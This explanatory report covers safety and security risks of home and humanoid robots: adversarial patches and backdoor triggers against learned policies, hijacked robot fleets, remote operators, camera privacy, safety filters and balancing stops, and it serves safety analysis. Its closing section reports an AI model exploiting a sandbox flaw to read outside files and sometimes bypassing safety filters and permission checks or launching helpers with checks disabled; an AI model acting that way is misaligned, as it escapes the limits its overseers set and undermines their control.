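One general defense against adversarial patches masks a different part of the image each time and runs the policy on every version. If the masks are large enough, at least one hides the whole patch, so when all the versions produce nearly the same action, the patch cannot have had much influence on it. Wang, Xu and Li cite a method called CertVLA that combines repeated masking with a check that the actions agree, and they note that it needs a lot of computation. If a policy takes a tenth of a second per run and the robot checks 36 versions one after another, each decision takes 3.6 seconds, which is far too long near a moving child. Running the checks in parallel would be faster but require more hardware. The guarantee also holds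 only for patches up to the assumed size, and the policy may still choose a bad action when there is no attack.

These defences work mainly against patches, and backdoors need different ones. A company can record who made each demonstration, verify that nobody has altered a model since its release, and remove data from sources it cannot trace. Many of the training-time defences in Li and colleagues' survey are meant to make learning safer in general, through better rewards, safety constraints or human feedback. These may not remove a hidden trigger, because the policy behaves well in every situation the developer thinks to test.

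### How likely these attacks are, and how dangerous

A patch attack seems unlikely in a private home, because the attacker has to put something in front of the robot, and anyone who can do that could also unplug it or cover its cameras. The patch must also look large to the camera. To match those in Xu and colleagues' tests, it has to fill about 22% of the image's width, which is about 45 cm at a distance of 1 m for a camera with a 90° field of view. Smaller patches can work too, but the ICCV study found that failures increased with size.

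Public spaces give attackers more opportunities. A shop robot that works at the same counter every day has a predictable view, much as it would in a laboratory, and somebody could hang a poster on a wall it faces. Thousands of strangers pass by, and some may want to make the robot freeze for fun. A moving delivery robot is a harder target because the pattern is in view only briefly. None of these studies reports an attack outside a laboratory, and their physical patch and ball tests used robot arms, so it is unclear how well the results apply to walking robots.

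An attacker can plant a backdoor without visiting any of the homes it affects. If many homes use the same tampered model, a common household object could trigger the backdoor in thousands of them. This takes more skill and access than hanging a poster, but it could do much more damage.

Most of the headline figures count failed tasks, and many of these failures, such as not picking up a bottle, are a nuisance but hurt nobody. Freezing is often safe for a robot arm on a table, but it may not be for a walking robot in mid-step.

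Wrong movements are more worrying. With the textured ball in view, the robot's hand was off course by an average of 19% to 27% of the distance between its start and end points. On a 40 cm reach, that is 8 to 11 cm, enough to hit a child standing beside the worktop. This kind of error may not show up in the success rate at all. In the ICCV study, interfering with one rotation of the hand made the arm move very differently, but it still finished many of its tasks because they did not depend on that rotation.

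These studies did not measure how hard the arm would have hit someone. Limits on speed and force would make many wrong movements less harmful even if the policy had no defence against the patch, though they would help little if the robot was holding a knife or hot oil.

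## Network access, remote operators and cameras

An attacker who gets in through a robot's network connections can be in another country and may reach thousands of robots at once, whereas a patterned ball affects only a robot that can see it. Makers can't simply remove these connections, because owners use them to assign chores and companies use them to help robots that get stuck.

### What each connection gives access to

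*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) maps the connections of the Unitree G1, the model that Tau adapts. These connections include a phone app, Bluetooth, a video link and Unitree's cloud servers. Home robots usually also depend on the household's Wi-Fi and on software updates, and some have a remote operator. The table shows what an intruder might gain from each connection, though the details vary between robots.

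| Connection | What an intruder could see | What an intruder could move or change |
|---|---|---|
| Phone app | Whatever the owner can see, often including maps and live video | Chores and schedules, and sometimes the robot's movements |
| Bluetooth | In the worst case, everything the robot senses | In the worst case, the whole robot, but only from nearby |
| Home network | Any data the robot sends unencrypted, and when it is active | The robot's connection, and its movements if it trusts devices on the same Wi-Fi |
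| Maker's servers | Stored recordings and maps, and perhaps live video, from every customer | Potentially every connected robot |
| Remote operator's station | The live view during a session | The arms and legs of the robot in that session |
| Software updates | Everything the robot senses | Anything that software controls, on every robot that installs the update |

NEO's owner can steer the robot from anywhere in the world with the app and a virtual-reality headset, according to SMARTmania. The owner could use this to let in a plumber, but a burglar with access to the owner's account might also be able to use the robot to open the door.

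A robot can send data to outside servers without being hacked. The G1 in the 2025 study constantly sent them sensor data and information about its state, without the user's explicit consent.

### Takeovers and near misses

In May 2024, hackers took over several Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuum cleaners in American homes. Daniel Swenson, who lives in Minnesota, found that somebody was using his robot's camera and remote control. He changed the password and restarted the robot, but it soon began moving again and shouted racist abuse at his family, according to Android Authority's *Hackers turn robot vacs across the US into obscenity-yelling machines* (2024). On the same day, another Deebot chased a dog around a home in Los Angeles. Five days later, a third shouted slurs at its owners in El Paso until they unplugged it, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial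 slurs and chase pets*.

Swenson pointed out that the intruder could have watched his family quietly. In *Robot vacuum hacked* (Fell, 2024), reporters for the Australian broadcaster ABC showed that this was possible by taking photographs through the camera of a consenting owner's Ecovacs robot from outside the building. The robot gave no sign of it. There have probably been more intrusions than the known cases, because a family is much more likely to notice an intruder who shouts than one who only watches.

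The Unitree case is more worrying because the robots are stronger. In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that gave an attacker within Bluetooth range full control of two Unitree robot dogs and two humanoids, including the G1. A compromised robot could then take over others nearby, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. The researchers' published demonstration only restarted the robot, but a two-legged robot that restarts while standing will probably fall. The official record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027*, rates the software flaw's severity at 7.3, or "high", but this score does not measure how badly the robot could hurt someone.

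IEEE Spectrum reports no attack on an owner's robot, and it is unclear whether the flaw ever affected Tau's robots. Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, told CBS News that the company uses its own cameras, networking and computers. This may have removed the flaw, but only if Tau also replaced or disabled the G1's original Bluetooth link.

The largest confirmed case came in February 2026. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, was trying to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a game controller when DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuum cleaners in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*). He could have watched live video, listened through the microphones and compiled floor plans of strangers' homes. OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026) reports that the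 flaw also allowed remote control. Azdoufal reported the flaw and did not exploit it. According to TechSpot, DJI says it stores its data on servers in the United States, but Azdoufal reached it from Spain, so customers can learn little about who can see their recordings from where a company stores them.

### Why one flaw can affect a whole fleet

Robots of the same model run the same software and usually connect to the same servers, so they often share the same flaws. Most household accidents, by contrast, are separate events. If robots caused one serious injury per million operating hours, 10,000 of them would cause about seven a year, usually weeks apart, so the maker would have time to investigate each one and warn other owners.

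Suppose instead that an attacker takes control of all 10,000 robots, and 1% of them seriously injure someone before anybody can stop them. That would be 100 injuries, perhaps within minutes, as many as ordinary accidents would cause in almost 14 years. If the chance of such an attack is 1% a year, it adds only one injury a year to the average. But the average is misleading, because the maker would have no time to learn from the first injury before the rest happened.

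Injury-free hours are poor evidence about the risk of an attack on a fleet of robots. The rule of three assumes that injuries are independent, but such an attack would cause many at once.

A whole fleet can also fail without an attacker. If a faulty update made robots cause one serious injury per 1,000 hours of use, a fleet of 10,000 robots, each running about two hours a day, would injure about 20 people on the first day. The maker can limit the harm by sending an update to a small number of homes first, as with a new robot.

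Stopping an attack is also harder with two-legged robots, because switching off the whole fleet would make every standing robot fall. Commanding the robots to kneel first would be safer, provided the attacker hadn't taken over the software that keeps them balanced.

### Remote operators as a safety measure

A trained person watching through the cameras can prevent many accidents. Koch says Tau's operators make sure people and robots don't get too close. They can also put a robot into a safety mode, in which it lies down on the floor. This suits a two-legged robot much better than cutting the power. But this protection depends on a network connection and the operator's limited view.

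Suppose a robot is moving at 1 m/s, and it takes half a second in total for the picture to reach the operator and the command to come back. Even if the operator reacts instantly, the robot covers

1 m/s × 0.5 s = 0.5 m

before it starts to stop. If v is the robot's speed, L the network delay, R the operator's reaction time and b the rate at which the robot slows down, the full stopping distance is

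d = v(L + R) + v²/(2b)

If a remotely operated robot is moving at 1 m/s, with a network delay of half a second, an operator reaction time of half a second and braking at 2 m/s², it travels 1.25 m before stopping. A child walking towards it at 1 m/s would cover 1.5 m in that time, so the two could collide if they started less than 2.75 m apart. Reducing the network delay to a tenth of a second shortens the robot's stopping distance by only 40 cm. Slowing the robot to 0.3 m/s reduces the distance to about 32 cm, even with the original delay. A remote operator is a weak protection against sudden contact unless the robot moves slowly or can stop by itself.

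It is less clear how much delay makes a legged robot unstable. Sabouri's survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) gives 50 to 200 milliseconds as acceptable for handheld controllers, but warns that a 50-millisecond delay can make a four-legged robot miss a step on stairs and fall. The warning probably matters most when the timing of the robot's steps depends on the connection. If the balancing software runs on the robot, a short delay should mainly affect where the robot goes. Most of the survey's evidence comes from other machines, such as drones and cars, and only 15 of its roughly 130 sources tested four-legged robots directly.

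Neither 1X nor Tau seems to have said publicly what its robot does if the connection drops during a session. A simple rule is that each command expires after a set time, and the robot stops unless it receives a new one. If that time is too short, every brief Wi-Fi problem interrupts the work, but if it is half a second, a robot moving at 1 m/s may travel another half metre on an old command.

Stopping may not be enough when a robot loses its connection to a remote operator. A robot holding a hot pan should put it down, and one standing on someone's foot should step off. The robot has to do this without the operator, who was there because it lacked the skill to act alone. An attacker could also jam the Wi-Fi, so the response has to be safe even if the connection fails at the worst possible time.

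Operators' attention is limited as well. Tau has one operator per robot, but Koch hopes to phase operators out around 2028 or 2029, and an obvious intermediate step is to have each one watch several robots. Suppose an operator watches five, and each needs help 5% of the time, independently of the others. When one needs help, the chance that at least one of the other four needs it too is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

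Sabouri notes that the headset's picture has to respond to head movements within 20 milliseconds to avoid cybersickness, a form of motion sickness. Steering a legged robot is more mentally demanding than steering a wheeled one, so even mild nausea could lead to a fall.

The operator may also see or hear too little. NEO's operator looks through two wide-angle cameras at about the eye height of an adult, and a toddler could be behind the robot or hidden by the laundry basket it is carrying. Tau's robots have extra cameras on their wrists, but the operator can't hear the household, so shouting "stop" has no effect. NEO's operator can hear, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, but is supposed to see people only as blurred shapes. The blurring makes it harder to tell whether a child is reaching for a pan or turning away from it. Switching off the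 microphones and blurring people both protect privacy but make the robots somewhat less safe.

### What the cameras record

1X and Tau offer very different terms. The table's details on 1X's NEO come from SMARTmania and BGR, and those on Tau come from KTVU and The Gadgeteer's *Tau's $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026).

| | NEO | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| When an operator can watch | During sessions that the owner schedules and approves | Throughout every visit |
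| Sign that someone is connected | Lights on the robot's ears change colour | An operator is always connected |
| People | Blurred | Unblurred |
| Rooms | Owner can bar any room | Bedrooms and bathrooms only if the customer opts in; customer can bar others |
| Use for training | Owner can refuse | A condition of the service |
| Storage | 1X gives no fixed period | Indefinite, unless the customer requests deletion |

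Tau charges a low price, but its customers also grant the company a permanent, worldwide licence to use the footage, which continues after they close their accounts. Tau can delete a recording on request, but it cannot remove what a model has already learned from it. Live video goes only to a station in Tau's building, though staff can open stored video from elsewhere. The company promises not to sell the data or use facial recognition.

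NEO's terms are better on almost every point, but it stays in the home all the time, while Tau's robots leave after one to three hours. 1X's published contract is also weaker than its promises. The *PRE-ORDER TERMS* (2025) require buyers to consent to 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which, in the version from the day before the launch, covers customer accounts and website visits but has no specific rules for robot video. 1X may add more specific terms before it delivers the robots. NEO also sends some sensor data to 1X's servers when it works autonomously, although the company says it does not store this data there.

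Blurring people leaves most of a home visible. SMARTmania mentions letters on the table and dishes in the sink, and the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg raised a similar worry about receipts and bills with CBS News. An operator could also see a medicine label, the type of lock on the door or the fact that only one bed is in use. Blurring doesn't affect sound, and a listener who knows someone's voice can recognize them even when their face is hidden.

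If the robot blurs faces before sending its images, the servers never receive the unblurred faces. If a server blurs them later, anyone who breaks into that server may find the originals. In either case, an intruder who controls the robot might see the images before the blurring.

Recordings can also leak without a break-in. In 2020, test versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 photographed testers' homes to train its software, and gig workers in Venezuela labelled the images. Some of the photos, including one of a woman on the toilet, ended up in private social media groups, SMARTmania reports. The testers had agreed to the data collection, and both iRobot and the labelling company said sharing the images broke their contracts. Tau only lets its labelling contractor view the footage, but a worker could still photograph the screen.

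Privacy could limit sales even if home robots never injured anyone. In a TechRadar poll of WhatsApp followers, reported in *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, 340 of 870 respondents called a robot that learns from data in their home awful and a total breach of privacy. Only 48 were happy to let NEO train there. Respondents chose to take part, so the result is weak evidence about the wider public.

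### Protections

Many of the necessary tools already exist. Sabouri rates protections for a robot's communications at 7 to 9 on a nine-point scale of technological readiness, and defences for its perception or its operator at 3 to 5. The flaws at DJI and Unitree therefore look more like poor engineering than unsolved research problems.

One basic precaution is to give each robot its own cryptographic keys, as Boston Dynamics does with its robot dog Spot. Unitree's robots have had credentials that worked across the fleet, so a secret taken from one robot could give access to many others. But separate keys are not enough if the maker's servers don't check which robots each customer may access.

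Signed updates prevent an attacker from installing forged software. The maker signs each update with a secret key, and the robot rejects any update whose signature doesn't match. Signing works even if the attacker controls the server that delivers the update. It does not help if the maker signs a faulty update or loses its key, and it cannot stop an attack through a flaw in software already on the robot.

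A maker can reduce the damage from such an attack by putting the speed and force limits in a separate controller that nobody can reprogram over the network. An intruder could then steer the robot but not make it swing its arm at full speed. 1X says that NEO's main onboard computer handles safety-critical functions as well as perception and reasoning. Running these functions onboard should keep them working when the internet fails, but unless NEO also has a separate controller, an intruder who gains access to that computer might be able to change the limits. Motion limits would not prevent an intruder from watching the family or using the robot to unlock the front door.

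Local operation removes much of the privacy risk. Matic Robots' *Privacy Policy* states that its cleaning robot processes everything on the device, and that the company collects no video or audio except for support that the owner has authorised. A maker that does this gives up most of its training data and the use of remote operators, so Tau could not work this way yet. A robot that operates locally can still have a flaw that somebody nearby could exploit over Bluetooth.

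Makers also need to act when outsiders report flaws, which cybersecurity law increasingly requires. Researchers had warned Ecovacs about serious weaknesses months before the 2024 takeovers, and one of them judged the company's first fix inadequate. Makris and Finisterre contacted Unitree in May 2025, but the company stopped replying in July. Nine days after they went public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes. DJI had not fully fixed the Romo's security flaw when the story broke, as TechRadar reported in *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo*. The company has promised Azdoufal $30,000, according to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026).

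A maker can fix a flaw on its own servers for every customer at once, but it has to update each robot to fix a flaw in the robot's software. Makris warned that an intruder could stop a Unitree robot from installing such an update. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, advises owners to turn off Bluetooth and keep the robot on an isolated Wi-Fi network. These steps make it harder for someone nearby to get in, but they would not have protected the owners of DJI's vacuum cleaners, because the flaw in those was on the company's servers.

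## Safety layers outside the learned policy

A robot maker that cannot prove a learned policy safe can add simpler, independent components that override it. The policy proposes each movement, and these components limit, slow or stop that movement. They act on the movement itself, whereas language guardrails check plans and failure detectors monitor whole tasks.

This arrangement makes rare injuries easier to rule out. Suppose the policy makes a dangerous movement once in 100 hours, and the protective layer misses one such movement in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous movement gets through once in

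100 × 1,000 = 100,000 hours

Showing that injury rate directly would take about 300,000 injury-free hours. The maker could instead stage 3,000 dangerous movements in front of a dummy and check that the protective layer stops every one. The calculation fails if the policy and the protective layer depend on the same part. A smear of grease on a shared camera could make the policy swing the arm at a child and also hide the child from the protective layer.

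Tsai and colleagues assume two conditions for this kind of protection. The parts that carry out the task may fail but must not be able to bypass the safety mechanism, and the robot must still have enough information, time and control to act safely. Good engineering can meet the first condition, but the second is much harder to meet in a home.

### Limits built into the machine

The simplest layer is a mechanical limit on force, which needs no software. If a motor and its gears can push with at most 100 N, neither a faulty policy nor an intruder can make them push with 300 N.

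Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss company, took this approach with AIR, a factory humanoid unveiled in November. Like NEO, AIR has light, tendon-driven arms that give way on contact. It runs on wheels instead of legs. The company says that AIR's safety comes from its construction, not from software that restrains it, but the announcement gives no measured contact forces.

Weak arms limit what a robot can do. Lifting a 15 kg suitcase with one arm takes more force than the clamping limit for an adult's chest, so a robot strong enough to do this needs a safeguard other than weak arms.

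### Safety functions with a stated failure rate

A safety function, such as a speed limit or protective stop, is built to fail no more often than a stated rate. Engineers grade these functions by performance level, from a (the lowest) to e. The table combines the failure rates in Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* with the defaults for industrial robots in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. The third column assumes 10,000 robots that each run two hours a day.

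| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures a year in the fleet | Industrial default |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 73 to 730 | – |
| b | 1 in 333,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 22 to 73 | Usual level for very weak robots |
| c | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 333,000 | 7 to 22 | Emergency stop |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0.7 to 7 | Protective stop; reduced speed of at most 250 mm/s |
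| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0.07 to 0.7 | – |

Like the contact limits, these defaults do not bind makers of home robots, because ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes consumer products.

A dangerous failure disables the safety function, but it hurts someone only if the robot needs that function before anybody notices the fault. Suppose a protective stop fails once in a million hours and the robot tests it every ten hours. A fault then stays hidden for five hours on average, so the stop has about a one in 200,000 chance of being broken at any given moment.

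The emergency stop has a lower default than the protective stop because the protective stop works automatically, while the emergency stop is a backup that depends on somebody reaching a button.

Engineers can get these figures without watching robots for millions of hours. They calculate them from the failure rates of the components, the number of backup parts, the share of faults that self-tests catch, and the chance that one cause disables several parts. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, cite an example from Siemens, their employer. In an ordinary emergency stop, the button and its wiring contribute 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, and the safety computer with its inputs and outputs contributes 5. The rest of the chain is two contactors, which are switches that cut the power. Either can cut it alone, but one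 of the calculations is based on the cautious assumption that a tenth of failures would disable both.

A performance level measures how reliably a function works, not whether it is the right function. For example, a level d speed limit of 250 mm/s would not prevent a robot from pushing a knife into somebody at that speed.

### Keeping a distance

A robot can also avoid contact by stopping before a person reaches it. The required distance depends on how far both can move before the robot comes to rest. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* writes the industrial formula in terms of speeds and times, here with the two position errors combined:

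S = (vᵣ + vₕ) × t(react) + (vᵣ/2 + vₕ) × t(stop) + C + Z

Here vᵣ is the robot's speed and vₕ the person's. During the reaction time, both keep approaching at full speed. While the robot brakes, its average speed is half its starting speed, but the person keeps walking. C is how far a hand or arm can enter the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

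If the system cannot measure the person's speed, the industrial rules set an assumed speed of 1.6 m/s, or 2.0 m/s at distances below half a metre (Bricher and Müller, 2025, *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*).

Suppose a robot is wiping a worktop at 0.5 m/s when someone walks in. It reacts in 0.2 seconds and stops in another 0.3. Let Z be 16 cm and C zero, since Bricher and Müller count a depth camera's detection error under Z. The robot must then start reacting when the person is

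(0.5 + 1.6) × 0.2 + (0.25 + 1.6) × 0.3 + 0.16 ≈ 1.14 m

away. The person's walking accounts for 80 cm of this and the robot's movement for less than 18 cm. Halving the arm's speed would therefore save only about 9 cm if the times stayed the same, while halving the reaction time would save 21 cm. If the robot had to wait 0.62 seconds for its learned policy to respond, as in the earlier example of action chunks, the distance would grow to about 2 m. A child running at 3 m/s would need about 1.8 m even with the faster reaction.

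Many homes do not have that much space. The gap between two facing rows of kitchen units is often about 1.2 m, so the robot would stop almost every time somebody came in and stay still while they cooked.

Bricher and Müller's system slows the robot arm instead of stopping it when a person comes close. At the lower speed, contact should stay within the force and pressure limits. They tested the system on an arm that tightened screws on an engine block while a worker did other jobs beside it. The best version finished more than 15% sooner than with a standard laser scanner, and up to 35% sooner than when the arm always moved slowly. The test had one participant and one task, so the exact percentages may not hold for other workers or tasks.

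The same method would suit a robot that dusts or tidies in a narrow kitchen. But a robot carrying a knife or a pan of hot oil would need the full distance or an empty room, because no contact speed is safe with either object.

### Filters that correct the policy's commands

A rule that slows the whole robot also slows movements that lead away from the person. A control barrier function is more selective. It defines a safety margin h, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit, and requires that

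dh/dt ≥ −αh

The margin may shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. The constant α sets how quickly it may shrink.

In one dimension, let d be the distance to a person and 0.3 m the minimum, so h = d − 0.3. If the person is 0.8 m away, h is 0.5 m. With α at 1 per second, the distance may shrink by at most

αh = 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 m/s

At a distance of 0.5 m, the limit falls to 0.2 m/s, and at 0.3 m it is zero. If the robot always approached as fast as the rule allowed, its distance beyond the 0.3 m point would be 0.5 × e^(−t) metres after t seconds. It would be about 0.32 m away after three seconds and would never quite reach 0.3 m.

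At each step, a filter looks for the permitted command u closest to the policy's command:

minimise ‖u − u(policy)‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

If the policy commands 0.8 m/s towards the person, the filter reduces this to 0.5 m/s. It leaves a command of 0.3 m/s unchanged, and it does not restrict movement away from the person.

The closing speed includes the person's own movement. If the person 0.8 m away walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the robot has to back away at 0.5 m/s to satisfy the rule. A robot with a worktop behind it cannot back away, so no command satisfies the rule.

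*VLSA* applies such a filter to the actions of π0.5. A vision-language model names the object most likely to be in the way, depth cameras locate it, and the filter encloses the object and the gripper in ellipsoids that must not touch. In simulated tabletop tasks with an added obstacle, the filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. When it controlled the gripper's position but not its rotation, the share rose from 18.7% to 77.9%.

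The filter also raised the average task success rate from 57.8% to 67.5%, probably because π0.5 often knocks obstacles into its own path. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

The paper proves that the gripper will never hit the obstacle, assuming that the system has found the right obstacle and that the ellipsoid encloses all of it. In practice, about three runs in ten still had a collision. Most of these collisions came from errors in perception, and a few may have involved the elbow, which the filter does not protect. One processing step discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the object's centre, which could remove the points on a kettle's spout.

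VLSA sets α to 10 per second, so a gripper moving at 0.5 m/s starts to slow only 5 cm before the limit and then brakes at up to 5 m/s². That may be fine near a milk carton, but a person would probably want more warning.

VLSA also locates the obstacle only at the start of a task. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for obstacles that move. Its filter, KNOWS, tracks every object 20 times a second. The table gives averages over four sets of simulated tasks, calculated from the individual results. The filter in the middle row is modelled on VLSA but gets the obstacle's exact starting position from the simulator.

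| Filter | Collisions, fixed obstacle | Finished without collision | Collisions, moving obstacle | Finished without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 16% | 76% | 21% |
| Set once at the start | 21% | 59% | 71% | 26% |
| KNOWS | 27% | 57% | 27% | 56% |

A filter set only at the start was almost useless against moving obstacles, although each obstacle moved for only 1.5 seconds before stopping. KNOWS worked about as well with moving obstacles as with fixed ones, but it still let the gripper hit something in more than a quarter of runs. It also lowered the average success rate on the longest task set from 56% to 43%.

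Updating the filter takes 49 of the 50 milliseconds available per step, on a workstation with two large graphics processors. A home robot with a smaller computer might need a simpler tracker.

KNOWS also depends partly on the learned policy. The robot has to touch the object it is reaching for, so KNOWS uses the policy's internal attention to identify that object and removes it from the list of obstacles. If a similar filter also tracked people and the policy mistook a hand for a cup, the filter could remove the hand from the list.

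### The person detector is a learned model too

A safety filter can protect only the people its sensing system detects. In a home, that system is usually another neural network, with weaknesses like those of the policy.

Bricher and Müller compared four kinds of learned detector with a motion-capture system. Within 4 m of the camera, the best one located body parts to within 15 cm. Beyond 5 m, errors could exceed 50 cm. Hidden or outstretched arms were harder to locate, and in some poses one type of detector did not find the person at all. The tests used a single adult in a laboratory, which is an easier case than a toddler under a table at home.

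Such misses can easily be more frequent than failures of the electronics. If people approach the robot five times an hour and the detector misses one approach in 10,000, it misses one every 2,000 hours on average, while a level d stop fails at most once in a million hours. To match level d, the detector could miss only one approach in 5 million. By the rule of three, showing this would take 15 million approaches without a miss.

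Most missed detections would hurt nobody, since people usually walk past the robot. The detector also gets many images of each approach, but its errors across them are correlated, so if it fails to recognise a crawling child in one image, it will probably fail in the next.

A laser scanner avoids the problem because it measures the distance to whatever is there, and factories already use certified ones. But a conventional scanner cannot distinguish a person from a chair, and a robot that stopped for everything nearby could never pick up a cup. A maker could use the scanner to limit how fast the robot drives or walks near any object, and the learned detector to control the speed of the robot's arms.

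### Stopping a robot that has to balance

All these layers need a safe response once they detect danger. For most machines, that means cutting the power, but a two-legged robot would fall.

Ding and colleagues traced where this breaks the chain of stated failure rates. They had a Unitree G1 move small cubes in a 3 by 1.5 m work area with a light curtain (a row of light beams) across the open side. If someone breaks a beam, a certified safety computer sends a stop command to the robot by radio.

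Everything up to that command can reach level e. In an ordinary machine, two contactors with a known failure rate then cut the power. In the G1, the balancing software instead has to bring the robot to a steady stand. It runs on a computer with no safety rating, and nobody has established how often it fails, so the whole chain has no performance level. If the software failed to stop the robot safely once in 1,000 hours, the chain would fall short even of level a, however good the electronics before it were.

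Whether a stop succeeds also depends on when it starts. A robot with both feet on the floor can usually stand still, while one in mid-step with a laundry basket may not be able to. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a network to tell the difference. For each state x of the robot, it estimates

V(x) = P(the robot reaches a stable stand in time, without falling or hitting anything forbidden | x)

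The researchers copied recorded states of the robot into a simulator, triggered a stop from each and noted whether it worked. Most stops succeeded, so they concentrated further trials near the boundary between success and failure. In use, the robot stops automatically when V falls below a chosen threshold, before it reaches a state from which it could no longer stop. They also ran the monitor on a physical G1.

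The monitor could prevent many falls, but it covers only a known task in a known environment. It also adds another learned model to the safety layer, which was supposed to be simple. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, point out that it gives a probability, not a certifiable guarantee.

### Hazards without a formula

A barrier function needs a margin that the robot can calculate. Distance to a hand is easy to calculate, but no obvious number measures how close a robot is to giving someone the wrong pill. Sinha and colleagues credit decades of progress in physical safety to its general formalism, which semantic safety still lacks.

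Researchers are trying to have models supply the missing constraints. Tsai and colleagues describe several attempts:

- One filter restricted a physical robot arm differently when it held a cup of water than when it held a dry sponge. It also blocked the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove.
- CORE, a system for robots that move around, infers rules from camera images, finds the areas they apply to and keeps the robot within safe boundaries.
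- Latent Safety Filters learn to predict outcomes such as an object toppling, which are hard to describe by hand.

Taheri and colleagues describe a navigation filter that converts safety instructions in ordinary language into limits on the robot's position and speed, then changes the planned path as little as it can.

In 30 trials of CORE on a four-legged robot, the remaining failures came from misunderstanding the situation or misplacing the boundary, not from failing to enforce a correct one. Both CORE and VLSA therefore seem to fail mainly at the learned step, before mathematical enforcement begins.

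Speed is also a problem, because a large model may take seconds to decide which rule applies, while the filter has to act within milliseconds. The model can choose the rules and leave a fast filter to enforce them, but it has to keep the rules current, since a rule can become outdated as easily as an obstacle's position. If the model allows a hot pan near the edge of the hob because the kitchen is empty, it has to revise that rule when a toddler walks in.

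### How Agility plans to work near people

Agility Robotics has combined more of these layers than most humanoid makers have described publicly. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of its two-legged Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell over if communication failed. A later version moved the controller on board, where it could step in if the main software made a mistake, and added a controlled stop before the power went off. Even so, every Digit at a customer's site has worked behind barriers.

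Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is supposed to work without them. Its sensors and AI software scan for people, and a separate safety controller makes the robot respond if someone gets too close, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. The robot can move around the person, stop or sit down, and it uses lights and sounds to show what it is about to do. Sitting makes sense for a 129 kg robot because it would fall a much shorter distance if it then lost power.

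In TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, contrasts this range of responses with a robot that simply switches off and needs restarting. He said Digit uses several kinds of vision-based sensors but would not say exactly which sensors it has.

Agility is also adding protection from outside the robot. FORT Robotics, a safety company, supplies a portable stop control and systems that extend Digit's awareness beyond its own sensors, according to *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026). A sensor on a warehouse wall could detect somebody behind a shelf before the robot could. Families could install similar sensors, though many would not want more cameras at home.

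Agility's goal of "cooperative safety" means that people and robots share a space at a safe distance, not that contact would be harmless. For illustration, if Digit walked at 1 m/s, reacted in 0.3 seconds and needed a second to stop, the separation formula with the same 16 cm of position error would give about 3 m. That much space is available in many warehouses but few living rooms.

Digit 5 is still unproven, and early access is due in the first half of 2027. Agility says homes will need far more advanced safety technology and much more evidence. Its business chief, Daniel Diez, says the way into the home is through industry (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026).

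That is probably a good way to test the controller, the stops and the legs, but it would test the person detector on hardly any toddlers.

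## How the case for a robot's safety differs from the case for a chatbot's

Filters, speed limits and stops justify putting a robot in a home only if its maker can show that together they cover the dangers of a stated use. That argument is called a safety case. Chatbot makers publish a rough equivalent, called a system card, with each major model, and many robots now run on the same kinds of model. But chatbot makers rely heavily on finding and correcting mistakes after release, which robot makers have much less room to do.

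### What chatbot makers test and monitor

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 was published on 1 September and is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra filters that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly.

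Some tests measure what the model could help a user do. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Other tests cover harmful requests, instructions hidden in documents and web pages, and unprompted misbehaviour. Testers also tried to get past Fable's filters and found no jailbreak of critical severity. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, with some help from outside evaluators. One outside evaluator saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed test environment, to read files outside it.

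Anthropic also monitors its own staff's use of the model. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, the model worked around a safety filter or a permission check, or started helper programs with those checks switched off. That is a low rate for a chatbot. If 10,000 robots each did ten tasks an hour for two hours a day, and bypassed their checks in 0.01% of those tasks, there would be 20 such cases a day.

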